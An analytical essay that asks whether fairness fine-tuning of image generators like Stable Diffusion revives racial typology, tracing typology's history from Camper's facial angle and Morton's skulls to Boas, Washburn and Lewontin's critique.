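# Do fairness objectives for image generators revive racial face types?

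## What is the charge, and what would count as evidence for it?

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions. For many occupations, they usually depict a white man when the description doesn't specify race or sex. Developers have tried several remedies, including retraining the model. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, for the face of an "electrical and electronics repairer" and got mostly white men. They then retrained the model towards equal shares of men and women and of four racial groups, using a classifier (software that assigns a face to a group) to count the results. The mix of repairers changed even though repairers were not among the thousand occupations used in the retraining.

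Their bias score for each prompt is the gap between two groups' shares of the pictures, averaged over every pair of groups, so zero means equal shares. Gender bias for the repairer fell from 0.84, a split of 92 to 8, to 0.11, roughly 56 to 44. Racial bias fell from 0.48 to 0.10. With four groups the score cannot exceed 0.5, the value when every face falls in one group, so the original pictures were about as lopsided as they could be. The retrained model came close to equal shares but did not reach them. A split of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, for example, would also score 0.10.

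The charge against this sort of remedy is that it revives a discredited theory of race. To even out the groups, developers need a short list of them and some standard for what a face from each looks like. Racial typology, which sorted humanity into a few physical types until anthropologists gave it up in the twentieth century, relied on a similar list and similar standards.

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) made an early version of the argument in *Auto-essentialization*, which is about software that analyses faces and focuses mainly on gender. They wrote that balancing error rates across groups leaves in place the premise that social categories have an essence a machine can detect in the face. *Facing Identity* (2024) extends the complaint to generated faces, arguing that criticism should go beyond skewed training data to how generators construct race and gender through the face. Engelmann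 and Susser (2026) give a recent philosophical version in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. They argue that tuning a model to depict a culture more accurately can itself become essentialist, because it fixes a contested and changing group as a target. None of these works is mainly about retraining a generator towards racial shares, so applying the charge to that practice partly extends what they say.

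The accusation is an odd one to bring against an anti-racist measure, since typologists commonly ranked their types, whereas Shen and colleagues want every group to appear in every job in equal numbers. The skew they set out to correct is real and persistent. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators prompts such as "a person" and "someone", and a classifier labelled about 96 per cent of the 3,200 resulting people white. GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men, and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly women. Not every generator favours white faces, however. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found them over-represented in Imagen 4 Fast's pictures of occupations, relative to United States census figures, but under-represented overall in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. According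 to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation: Diversity failures in AI image generation*, companies responded to criticism of white male defaults by adding diversity techniques of their own, some of which backfired.

Shen and colleagues concede part of the charge. They write in their ethics statement that any attempt at debiasing has to define what visually represents a protected group, and that their reliance on face classifiers risks marginalising people with "atypical facial features". They know of no fully satisfactory solution.

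### How the pictures and the labels come about

Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures in small steps, typically a thousand, until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network estimates. Faster methods need only about twenty rounds. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that influence the network's estimate in every round. The same prompt gives a different person when the starting noise changes, so each prompt corresponds to a distribution of faces. The complaint about the repairer concerns that distribution, since no single picture of a white repairman is wrong in itself.

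Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower objective, changing some of its numerical weights. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues adjusted only the text encoder, changing how the prompt steers the picture, and left the noise-estimating network unchanged. Training aimed to reduce a number, called the loss, that penalised departures from the mix of groups they had chosen.

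A classifier learns from labeled examples. Given a face, it returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, and the probabilities add up to one. An output of 0.9 for "Black" means that, by the network's measure, the face strongly resembles the training faces with that label, not that the person has nine-tenths African ancestry. A generated face has no person behind it for the label to be right or wrong about. A face that suits two labels, or none, still gets probabilities that add up to one, and those probabilities can't distinguish a mixed appearance from a blurry image.

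In this debate, "representation" means who appears in the pictures, and how. Engelmann and Susser place such questions under "representational fairness", which concerns how people perceive social groups and what status they grant them, rather than the distribution of jobs, loans and other goods. Representation fine-tuning is an unrelated technique in which engineers edit a network's "representations", the internal numbers it computes between input and output.

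### Typology and the ideas close to it

Typology sorts people into a few types, defines each by a characteristic form, and treats departures from that form as impurity or noise. Anthropologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries sorted people this way by skin colour, hair, stature and head shape, often using craniometry, the measurement of skulls.

Essentialism about race goes further and tries to explain the types. It holds that members of a race share an underlying nature that makes them members and explains their other traits. Brewer (2025), in *Race as a Regulatory Kind*, describes a classical version in which that nature was biological and inherited, and supposedly fixed intelligence and temperament as well as bodily form. Brewer rejects it, arguing that human variation is continuous and overlapping, and that no trait or set of traits occurs in every member of a so-called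 race.

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character or other inner traits from the face. Demographic inference is the use of software to assign race, gender or age to a person from an image. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) deliberately combine the two, using "physiognomic AI" to cover the inference of protected class status as well as of character and ability. That may suit their legislative purpose, but here it would settle the question by definition. A program that only labels a face "Asian" makes a demographic inference but no claim about the person's character. Essentialism also doesn't depend on the face. For example, American rules under which one Black ancestor made a person Black could apply to someone whom every stranger took for white.

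The most useful way to tell typology from ordinary talk about groups is the contrast that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1959 between typological and population thinking. A typologist treats the type as real and the differences among individuals as error around it, whereas a population thinker treats the individuals and their differences as real and the average as an abstraction computed from them. Two people could compute the same average from the same thousand faces and still disagree about whether the faces are imperfect copies of it.

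Mayr did not think this required giving up racial terms. Brewer points out that Mayr used "geographic race" and "subspecies" interchangeably, and thinks the ambiguity left room for the idea of natural races to survive in the language of populations. So we can infer little from a fairness method's use of race labels, and more from how it treats faces that fit those labels badly.

### Four assumptions to look for

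Typology combined several assumptions, and a fairness method could make one of them without the others. For analysis, this report divides them into four below. Neither the typologists nor their critics set them out in this form.

The fixed-kinds assumption is that people fall into a small number of distinct, stable groups. A method makes this assumption if every face must belong to exactly one group and the developers defend their list as the true one. A method avoids it if the list can change with the purpose, or if faces can fall between groups. The repair method of Shen and colleagues gives evidence on both sides. They began with seven racial categories and merged them into four because trained classifiers struggled to tell some of them apart; white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces became one class. Merging the categories for that reason suggests that the researchers did not consider the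 original seven natural divisions. Yet the new list still assigns each face to one group, and they acknowledge that their method does nothing for people of mixed background. Even if a classifier could tell the groups apart, that would not show that they are natural kinds. Brewer makes a similar point about genetic clusters, which depend in part on how many groups an analyst tells the software to find. A trait can also be heritable and geographically clustered without defining a race, as with the ability to digest milk in adulthood.

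The readable-face assumption is that a person's group can be read from the face. In its strong form, the face reveals a fact about the person. In its weak form, viewers mostly agree on how a face looks to them. The weak form is a claim about perceived race, and it may be all that a fair mix of pictures requires. Mucher and colleagues tested agreement on 300 generated faces with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two members of the team scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with the AI classifier. A related measure of agreement among all three was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. The researchers conclude that racial labels for generated faces have no possible ground truth. Developers who treat the classifier's label as the face's actual race make the strong assumption. Developers need only the weak one if they check the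 label against varied human viewers and report where those viewers disagree.

The typical-form assumption is that each group has a characteristic face and that the faces closest to it are the group's best examples. This assumption is central to Mayr's contrast, and its effects can be measured. If a method relies on it, retraining should favour faces that the classifier assigns to a group with high confidence, and within-group variation (the differences among faces generated for one group) should shrink. If this variation stays the same or grows, the charge is much weaker.

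AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki provide an example of such evidence in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). They generated 1,000 images per race with the model SDXL, turned each into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar images close together), and measured how close each image was to the others of its race. But the embeddings came from their racial classifier, and a network trained to tell races apart may well place faces of the same race closer together. Mucher and colleagues instead used a general image embedding and a face-recognition embedding. In all three models they tested, faces classified as Black resembled one another more than faces in other groups did. However, they tested the models as released, so their finding doesn't isolate the effect of a fairness method. That would require comparing the same model before and after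 retraining, with the same prompts and starting noise. One result already counts against a simple link between using racial categories and producing similar faces. AlDahoul and colleagues also built a version of SDXL for greater facial diversity, with the help of real faces that their classifier had sorted by race, and it produced more varied faces for every race.

The last assumption, the explanatory one, is that belonging to a group explains a person's character, ability or way of life. The remedies look least like typology here because they aim to stop race from predicting who repairs electronics, but they can still fail. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, given the prompt "face of successful man with his house", earlier debiasing methods changed the house along with the man's race. Its own method changed what the paper calls racial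 attributes and preserved the house. A changed house alone doesn't show stereotyping, but if a method consistently gave darker-skinned men poorer houses, that would be good evidence of the explanatory assumption. Surroundings that stay the same, or vary independently of race, would count against it.

### How strong a claim?

Critics can mean different things by the charge. The mildest version is that a method uses the old categories. Anyone can check this by reading the label list, and it is at least partly true of Shen and colleagues' method, since several of its groups have rough counterparts in the older typologies. But this alone proves very little, because censuses also use racial categories, as do the audits that exposed the skew.

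A more serious version of the charge is that a method needs the old assumptions to work. Developers could test this by removing an assumption. They could redraw the list of groups, let faces count towards more than one, or stop rewarding the faces on which the classifier is most confident. If the white male default still recedes, the method did not need that assumption, whatever its designers believed. The charge is supported if the method no longer reduces that default.

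The most serious version of the charge is that the outputs teach viewers the old assumptions about race. This could be true even of a method that does not rely on those assumptions, because pictures can look like types for reasons their makers never intended. Establishing it would take more than inspecting code or images. It requires an experiment that randomly assigns viewers to see either the retrained pictures or the originals, then asks them whether races are distinct, natural and revealing of character. Mucher and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sim and colleagues in which exposure to biased AI outputs measurably increased implicit bias. That is relevant, but implicit bias is an attitude towards groups, whereas essentialism is a belief about what groups are, and a set of pictures might reduce the first while strengthening the second. The comparison group matters too, because the original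 pictures are not a neutral sample of humanity. The two commercial systems that Balestri tested produced a white person about 96 times in 100.

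## How did anthropologists sort skulls and faces into types?

The four assumptions entered anthropology at different times. Between about 1760 and 1900, anatomists, physicians and colonial officials devised several ways of sorting heads, and they often disagreed about what the results meant.

### Camper's angle and Blumenbach's varieties

The Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper (1722–1789) wanted to draw the heads of different peoples accurately. He placed skulls on a table behind a frame strung with threads and viewed each point straight on with one eye, which kept perspective from distorting the outline. He then drew two lines on the picture, a horizontal line from the base of the nose to the ear opening and a "facial line" from the front teeth to the forehead. The angle between them, called the facial angle, is smaller when the jaws project or the forehead recedes, and close to 90 degrees when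 the profile is upright.

Camper measured a facial angle of 42 degrees on a tailed monkey, 58 on a young orangutan, 70 on an African and on a Kalmyk (a member of a Mongol people), and 80 on a European. Greek sculptors had carved faces with angles of up to 100. He concluded that natural human faces fall between 70 and 80, but his evidence from outside Europe was thin. His African skull came from a youth still changing his teeth, and the Kalmyk skull had no lower jaw, so he used one from an elderly African.

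According to Meijer's *Petrus Camper (1722-1789)*, Camper hoped to refute the belief that mothers or midwives shaped foreign features after birth. He argued that the slope of the jaw determined the shape of the nose and lips, and that people find beautiful what they are used to. Later writers took a small facial angle as a mark of savagery or mental deficiency. Meijer blames them for the ranking, which seems only partly fair, because Camper himself lined the heads up from monkey to Greek statue and wrote that a face with an angle below 70 degrees begins to resemble a monkey's.

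Brace explains in *Facial Angle* that the angle also depends on two traits that evolve separately, the size of the braincase and the size of the teeth. He attributes the difference in angle between Camper's apes and humans to brain size, and the difference between the human heads to tooth size, so the series does not measure a single trait.

By 1795 the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach (1752–1840) had divided humanity into Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay varieties, using skin, hair, skull and features instead of one number. He illustrated them with five skulls, one per variety, chosen from about nineteen reasonably complete specimens. But he didn't think the boundaries were real. In the extracts that Bowersox reprints in *Blumenbach classifies humanity (1795)*, he warns that every variety has "innumerable exceptions" and that each passes into the next "by insensible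 degrees". He found no trait that belonged to all Ethiopians and to nobody else.

Blumenbach treated the Caucasian skull as the original form, from which the others diverged in two directions, and called it the most beautiful. It is hard to judge from the English how much of a ranking he intended, because Thomas Bendyshe's 1865 translation uses "beauty" for several different Latin words. He drew no conclusion about intellect from this, and collected books by Black authors as evidence that Africans' mental abilities equalled anyone else's.

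### The cephalic index and its relatives

In the early 1840s the Swedish anatomist Anders Retzius reduced the shape of the head to one ratio, the cephalic index:

100 × greatest breadth ÷ greatest length

The cephalic index is a skull's breadth as a percentage of its length, so a long, narrow head has a low index. *Establishment of Cephalic Index Using Cranial Parameters by Computed Tomography* gives the usual cut-offs. A skull below 75 is dolichocephalic (long-headed), one from 75 to 80 is mesaticephalic (medium), and one above 80 is brachycephalic (broad-headed). Two careful people measuring the same skull could differ by a millimetre, which can be enough to change its type. A skull 187 mm long scores 74.9 and is long-headed if its breadth is measured as 140 mm, but scores 75.4 and is medium if it is measured as 141 mm.

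Retzius began with only the long and broad classes of skull. *Decolonising the Present by Colonising the Past?* credits him with later adding a class between them, whereas *Sweden*, a historical and statistical handbook, credits other writers and reports that Retzius had seen intermediate skulls but was unwilling to give them their own class.

Anthropologists turned the index into a type by assigning a whole people to the class of its typical skull. The standard assignments put Chinese and European skulls in the medium class, and Andaman Islanders and Mongolians in the broad one. Retzius found both of his head shapes on every continent except Africa. The index alone could not reproduce the races that anthropologists already recognised, so he added other criteria, including whether the jaws projected. *The Origin of the Long-Skulled Germanic Race* traces how his combination of head shape,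 anatomy and geography established the scientific concept of a blond, long-skulled Germanic race.

The German scholar Zeune, a contemporary of Retzius, objected that Retzius had based his scheme on a simple opposition and ignored the height of the skull. A review of the period, *On the Form of the Skull as Supplying a Distinctive Character*, defended the scheme as the product of extensive research. Zeune accepted the idea of skull types but disagreed about how many there were. *Modern Anthropology*, an 1893 survey, records that in 1846 he proposed three types, high, broad and long, to match Europeans, Mongolians and Africans.

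Retzius also connected head shape with the mind. According to *Anthropology from the Margins*, he believed that the lobes of the cerebral hemispheres determine the shape of the human skull and that thinking takes place mainly in those hemispheres.

Paul Broca, who founded the Paris anthropological society in 1859, refined the instruments and divided the cephalic index into five classes, with intermediate grades on either side of the medium one. The same skull could thus belong to one of two, three or five classes depending on whose table an anthropologist used, and the measurements had no gaps to mark where one class ended and the next began. Franz Boas later questioned whether the index was even stable from parent to child. Broca also weighed brains at autopsy and took higher averages as a sign of greater intelligence.

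He developed a second ratio, the nasal index, which divides the breadth of the nasal opening by its height and multiplies by 100. His student Paul Topinard adapted it to living people, classing noses as narrow below 70, medium from 70 to 85, and broad above 85. A nose 50 mm high and 40 mm broad scores 80, which is medium. In 2019, researchers at IBM again used measurements of the face and skull, this time to describe a face dataset.

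Herbert Risley, a British official in India, began using Topinard's index in Bengal in the 1880s. His assistants measured samples of men from different castes, and Risley ranked the castes by their average scores. He announced that in eastern India, the wider a man's nose, the lower his social standing. He explained this pattern by race, claiming that narrow-nosed Aryan invaders had placed themselves above broad-nosed Dravidians and that caste had preserved the result. But when the averages of two castes differ by only a few points, many members of the lower caste have narrower noses than members of the higher one. Even if Risley's order was right, nobody could have told a man's caste from his face.

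### Morton's skulls and the dispute over them

Retzius had used a measurement to make classes. Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician with a collection of nearly a thousand skulls, instead took Blumenbach's five groups as given and looked for a measurement that separated them. He filled each braincase with white pepper seed and measured the seed's volume. The results were inconsistent, so he switched to lead shot. His 1839 averages, from seed, were 87 cubic inches for Caucasians, 83 for Mongolians, 81 for Malays, 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans. In his 1849 results, from shot, Caucasians were still highest at 92, but Native Americans, at 79, were now below Africans, at 83.

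Morton thought the races were separate creations. Scholars disagree about how far he equated skull size with intelligence. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, describes his skull measurements as a basis for ranking the intelligence of races, and notes that his opinions of the races closely matched their order by skull size. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, doubt that he equated the two, though they agree that he often described other races in highly racist terms.

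The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould made Morton notorious with a 1978 article and then *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). By Gould's reconstruction, switching from seed to shot raised Morton's African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by only 1.8. Because seed, unlike shot, packs down under pressure, Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously filled African skulls loosely and pressed extra seed into Caucasian ones.

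Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. They counted seven as mismeasured, each by more than 5.5 per cent. Morton's three largest overestimates were for an African, a Seminole and an Egyptian he considered "Negro", the opposite of the bias Gould alleged. Lewis and colleagues also found mistakes in Gould's arithmetic, some of which had raised the Native American average.

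Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement did not address Gould's suspicion about the seed measurements, because it confirmed only the shot measurements, which he had always accepted. Their logic is right, but Lewis and colleagues had identified another weakness in Gould's argument. Morton had published individual seed measurements only for Native American skulls, so Gould had to guess which African and Caucasian skulls went into the 1839 averages.

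Mitchell then found some of the missing seed measurements, which Morton had written in his own copy of an 1840 catalogue. They covered at least 51 skulls, 42 of which Mitchell could compare directly with the later shot measurements. The average change from seed to shot was 1.9 cubic inches for African skulls and 3.4 for Caucasian ones, the reverse of Gould's pattern. The comparison included only five African skulls, against 29 in the 1839 sample, so Gould's charge could still be true, but very little evidence now supports it.

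The dispute over Morton's seed measurements does not affect the case for typology, because an accurate average does not make a group a type. Lewis and colleagues, who defend Morton's measurements, write that human variation is generally continuous and lies mostly within populations. They add that skull capacity varies largely with climate, and that Native American groups alone cover the full range of average capacities.

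Mitchell compares Morton with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, who in 1836 published the weight of millet seed that filled each of 248 skulls. Tiedemann never calculated averages, but his figures give 39.6 ounces for Caucasians and 37.2 for Africans, much the same order as Morton's. Within each of the two groups, the smallest and largest skulls were more than 29 ounces apart. Tiedemann looked at the overlapping ranges, concluded that anatomy gave no reason to place Africans below Europeans in intellect, and praised the abolition of slavery. Morton organised similar data around the averages and found a hierarchy. Neither man explained his choice of statistic. Tiedemann's approach fits what Mayr, more than a century later, called population thinking, and Morton's fits what he called typological thinking.

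### Galton's average faces

Francis Galton, the English statistician who later coined the word "eugenics", wanted to make a visible average of several faces. His 1878 paper *Composite Portraits* describes how he pinned photographs of different people in a stack with their eyes aligned, then exposed a single plate to each in turn. With eight portraits and a normal exposure of eighty seconds, he exposed the plate to each face for ten seconds. Features that many sitters shared came out dark and sharp, and individual peculiarities almost vanished. Galton called the result "the portrait of a type and not of an individual".

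He treated the blur around the outlines as a measure of how far the sitters deviated from their common type, and compared it to shots scattered around a bullseye. The comparison makes the typical-form assumption plain, because it treats differences between faces as errors, like a marksman's misses, even though faces aren't attempts to hit a target.

Galton made his first composite portraits from photographs of convicts, which he got from the director of prisons. The composites were better looking than the men and lacked their "special villainous irregularities". He concluded that they showed the sort of man who was liable to fall into crime. Arguably, he had averaged away the features he was looking for. He also remarked that almost any two faces combine easily. A convincing composite is therefore no evidence that the sitters belong to one type.

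Galton proposed a stricter test for races, which was to photograph large numbers of people at random, make composites from separate batches, and check that the composites agreed. Agreement would show that the average was stable, as it would be for any large enough group. Hyde Clarke, who was at the meeting where Galton presented the paper, objected that an average was "an artificial term" and not a fact of nature. Galton's choice of groups lends some support to Clarke's objection, because it included Jewish schoolboys and members of the Royal Engineers, and even an army corps has an average face. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* argues that the method recast such social categories as biological ones.

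### People who did not fit

The American economist William Z. Ripley faced the problem of exceptions across Europe. For *The Races of Europe* (1899), he mapped head shape, colouring and stature separately, then grouped the traits that tended to occur in the same regions. This gave him three races: a tall, blond, long-headed Teutonic race; a stocky, broad-headed Alpine race; and a slight, dark, long-headed Mediterranean race.

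Few Europeans had all the traits of a single type. Ripley wrote that he asked Otto Ammon, who had measured thousands of heads in Baden, for a photograph of a pure Alpine man. Ammon could not supply one, because his broad-headed men were always too blond, too tall, too narrow-nosed or wrong in some other way. Ripley kept the type anyway, reasoning that long intermixture had scattered its traits among the population. He followed Topinard in treating race as an abstraction that nobody could observe directly, and wrote that his argument did not require any living person to match the type.

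Explaining misfits as mixtures protects a typology from almost any evidence. If a tall, blond, broad-headed man counts as a cross between the Teutonic and Alpine races, no individual can be evidence against either race. Earnest Hooton of Harvard went further in 1930, sorting the skulls from a single New Mexico pueblo into types such as "Pseudo-Negroid" and "Long-faced European", with a "Residual" group for the rest. But appeals to mixture did not always support racial hierarchy. At a German congress in 1885, the anatomist Kollmann called every European nation a mixture of races and used this to argue against claims that any one nation was superior.

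Typologists also disagreed about what their races explained. The French writer Georges Vacher de Lapouge, who used nearly the same three races as Ripley, described broad-headed people as mediocre and inert. Ripley thought social conditions were a better explanation than race for many of the regional differences that others attributed to head shape, such as those in suicide and divorce.

### Which assumptions each procedure made

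Some of the procedures are harder to classify than their reputations suggest. A cut-off needs no ideal example, since a skull that scores 74.9 counts as long-headed just as one that scores 65 does. Galton needed no fixed list of races for his photographic method, and he could use it to produce a typical face for a family as easily as for a nation. Where anthropologists measured bone, the readable-face assumption applies to the skull.

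| Procedure | Fixed kinds | Readable face | Typical form | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camper's facial angle | No; he saw only varieties | In part; his African and Kalmyk shared an angle | Yes; one profile stood for a people | No |
| Blumenbach's five varieties | No; each shades into the next | In part; several traits together, with exceptions | In part; the Caucasian skull was the original form | No |
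| Retzius's cephalic index | Yes; two classes | Yes, once he added other criteria | Not in the index; yes in the "Germanic race" | In part, through the brain |
| Broca's and Topinard's indices | In part; the classes were adjustable | In part; indices overlapped between peoples | Yes, as an abstraction from many people | Yes for Broca, from brain weight |
| Risley's nasal index | Yes; Aryan and Dravidian | Only for the averages of castes | Yes; an average stood for a caste | Yes; race explained rank |
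| Morton's skull capacities | Yes; separate creations | Not from capacity, which overlapped | Yes; an average stood for a race | Yes, though perhaps not through capacity |
| Galton's composites | No; any group would do | He hoped so | Yes | He hoped so, for criminals |
| Ripley's three races | Yes, as ancestral stocks | Rarely in any one person | Yes; misfits counted as mixtures | Often not |

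## Why did anthropologists abandon racial types, and what did they keep?

Ripley found no one who fitted his three European races, but he could keep them because he took them to be old and stable, however mixed the living population had become. Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, tested that stability by studying immigrant families in New York. His study is probably the best-known evidence against racial types, though the later objections from genetics were more fundamental.

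### Boas's immigrants

Anthropologists who hoped to trace races back through time needed a trait that surroundings could not alter. Many chose the cephalic index, the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard describe in *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* how Boas and 13 assistants measured 17,821 immigrants and their children between 1908 and 1910 for the United States Immigration Commission. The families came from seven groups, and the largest was about 6,000 Jews from eastern Europe. Boas compared children born in Europe with American-born children of the same group, sex and age. If race fixed head shape, the two sets of children should have matched.

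Jewish children born in America had a cephalic index (head breadth as a percentage of length) 2.0 points lower than those born abroad, a difference of 3.6 mm in breadth on a head 180 mm long. Among Sicilians, whose heads were longer relative to their breadth, the index was higher in the American-born, by 1.3 points in boys and 1.8 in girls. The American-born children of the two groups were therefore closer in head shape than the children born abroad.

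Boas tested two other explanations. Earlier immigrants might have differed from later ones, so he compared children with their own parents. Head shape might also have been changing in Europe, so he compared children born there in a given year with American-born children whose mothers had left in that year. The difference remained in both comparisons. He then went beyond his evidence, writing in 1910 that "the whole bodily and mental make-up of the immigrants may change", although he had not tested any mental traits.

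In 1928 Boas answered his critics by publishing 504 pages of handwritten measurements. Two teams later digitized them. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz concluded in 2002 that Boas was wrong, but Gravlee and colleagues concluded in 2003 that he was right on the whole. The averages below, from Gravlee and colleagues, are adjusted for age and sex and cover immigrants' children aged 25 and under in the four largest groups.

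| Group | Index, born in Europe | Index, born in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemian | 85.92 | 84.97 | −0.95 |
| Central Italian | 82.06 | 82.96 | +0.90 |
| Jewish | 84.61 | 82.94 | −1.67 |
| Sicilian | 78.95 | 80.31 | +1.36 |

The evidence was weak for the three smaller groups. Poles showed no detectable difference, and the results for Scots and for Hungarians and Slovaks were borderline. But the samples were so small that the tests would probably have missed a real change.

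Both teams can find support in these figures. The gap between Jewish and Sicilian children was 5.7 points among those born in Europe and 2.6 among those born in America. But European-born Bohemians and Sicilians were 7 points apart, about four times the largest change in any group. Jantz made this second comparison in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation* (2004), where he pointed out that long-headed parents still had long-headed children. He also blamed Boas's phrase "far-reaching changes" for later exaggerations of the result.

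Sparks and Jantz also argued from heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. They put it at 0.55 for head length and 0.61 for head breadth, and took this as evidence that genes mattered more than environment. In *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form*, Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard replied that heritability does not measure how much a trait would change in a different environment. Height can be highly heritable in a population where everyone eats equally badly, but better food would still make everyone taller. Their own rough heritability estimates for the cephalic index were 0.65 for children born in Europe and 0.41 for those born in America, who had grown up in a different environment from their parents.

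That evidence supports Boas more strongly than some of his own did. He had argued that the change grew with the time between a mother's arrival and her child's birth, but Gravlee and colleagues found that this interval explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in any group.

Much of the dispute is about what Boas needed to show. Any change within a generation seriously challenged the belief in permanent types. Showing that there are no inherited differences in head form would take far more evidence, and Boas never claimed that. He wrote in 1912 that the plasticity of types had limits. *Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans* credits him with recognising the effect of environment but accepts that he probably underestimated the genetic contribution.

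It is still uncertain why the heads changed. Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants*, attributed the change in Jewish children to parents no longer cradling infants in America, because the difference appeared before the age of five and stayed constant afterwards. Sicilian children had similar heads at five and diverged later, which Jantz and Logan attributed to impaired growth in poor American conditions. If they are right, Boas was mistaken to propose a single American influence. Their explanation gives typologists little support, though, because a measurement that depends on how parents lay a baby down is a poor guide to ancient ancestry. Jantz had also reported in 2004 that the skulls of both white and Black Americans became higher and narrower between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, a change he thought would have astonished Boas.

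### Washburn's new programme

Sherwood Washburn, then at the University of Chicago, wanted physical anthropologists to study how populations change. The National Library of Medicine's *artificial intelligence and physiognomy* reproduces the opening of his 1951 paper, *The New Physical Anthropology*, in which he complained that the old discipline was mainly a technique. Its practitioners measured the outside of the body, computed indices and sorted the results in much the same way whether they were studying races, criminals or army personnel.

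Anthropologists could borrow an explanation from genetics, which attributed differences between populations to mutation, natural selection, migration and drift (chance changes in how common a gene is, which matter most in small groups). These processes happen over time, so after Washburn, a typologist who declared a skull or a living person to be a mixture of two races also had to say when the two populations had met.

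In his presidential address to the American Anthropological Association, *The Study of Race* (1963), Washburn applied this to the San of southern Africa, then called Bushmen. Some anthropologists had described them as a cross between "Negro" and "Mongoloid". Washburn replied that nobody had proposed a migration route or considered how many people were involved, and that the archaeological record placed the San only in southern and eastern Africa. His objection also undermines Ripley's defence of the Alpine race, because mixture can explain why nobody matches a type only if there is independent evidence that the unmixed populations existed.

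Washburn kept the word "race". He accepted between six and nine races, corresponding to the major geographical areas where populations had diverged, but called them "open systems" that shaded into one another. He argued that their number depended on the purpose of the classification, and almost none of those he reviewed had stated a purpose. The only good purpose he could see was to explain how anatomical and genetic differences had arisen.

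### Clines, and traits that disagree

Genetic anthropologist Frank Livingstone wanted to drop races altogether, concluding in 1962 that "there are no races, only clines" (quoted in *Clines and Continuous Variation*). A cline is a gradual change in a trait, or in how common a gene is, across a geographical area. Skin colour is the standard example. LibreTexts' *Human Variation in Biological Anthropology Today* contrasts it with height, which also varies continuously but has no comparable geographical pattern.

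Different traits change in different directions from place to place, which is a greater difficulty for racial classification than the fact that they change gradually. The sickle-cell gene, for instance, protects against malaria, so it is common in malarial parts of Africa, the Mediterranean and India, and rare in parts of Africa without the disease. A map of the gene therefore looks very different from a map of skin colour. Gradual change alone would not rule out a useful classification, since people divide day from night although dusk has no sharp edge.

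Suppose an anthropologist sorts four people by skin color (dark or light) and by Topinard's nasal index, on which a nose above 85 counts as broad.

| Person | Skin | Nasal index | Group by skin | Group by nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Dark | 68 | Dark | Not broad |
| Ben | Dark | 92 | Dark | Broad |
| Clara | Light | 66 | Light | Not broad |
| Daniel | Light | 90 | Light | Broad |

Skin colour groups Amina with Ben and Clara with Daniel. The nasal index groups Amina with Clara and Ben with Daniel. Both groupings are accurate, but they have no pair in common. The anthropologist could give each combination of traits its own type, but ten traits with two values each would produce up to 1,024 types. Or the anthropologist could decide that skin colour marks the real races and explain Amina's nose as the result of mixture, but that assumes the races the sorting was supposed to establish.

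Washburn gave the example of Aboriginal Australians. Anyone committed to three primary races had to assign them to one, and their dark skin suggested the African race, although he thought they had nothing else in common with Africans. As late as 1950, some books classed part of the Aboriginal population as European and the rest as African.

However, traits in actual populations are not completely independent. People who live near one another tend to share ancestors, and therefore many slight genetic tendencies. The next dispute was over how much those tendencies add up to.

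### Lewontin's division and Edwards's reply

In 1972 the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated how much of human genetic diversity lies between races, using 17 genetic systems, including blood groups, and seven races defined along conventional lines. On average, 85.4 per cent of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race, and 6.3 per cent between races (Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2022, *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*). Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nothing could justify keeping it.

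He measured diversity by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the frequency of one variant of a gene, and the sum covers all its variants. Entropy is 0 when everyone has the same variant. With two variants, it reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally common. Suppose one of two variants has a frequency of 30 per cent in one population and 70 per cent in another of equal size. The entropy within each population is 0.88. In the two populations combined, where the frequency is 50 per cent, the entropy is 1. So 88 per cent of the diversity is within populations, even though the variant is more than twice as common in one as in the other.

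*The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) reports that Lewontin did the calculations on a long bus trip with a table of logarithms. Edge and colleagues note that later researchers got much the same result using many more genes, different populations and other statistical methods. The abstract of *Patterns of Human Diversity, within and among Continents* puts the share of genetic diversity among continental groups in earlier DNA studies at about 10 per cent, somewhat above Lewontin's figure for races.

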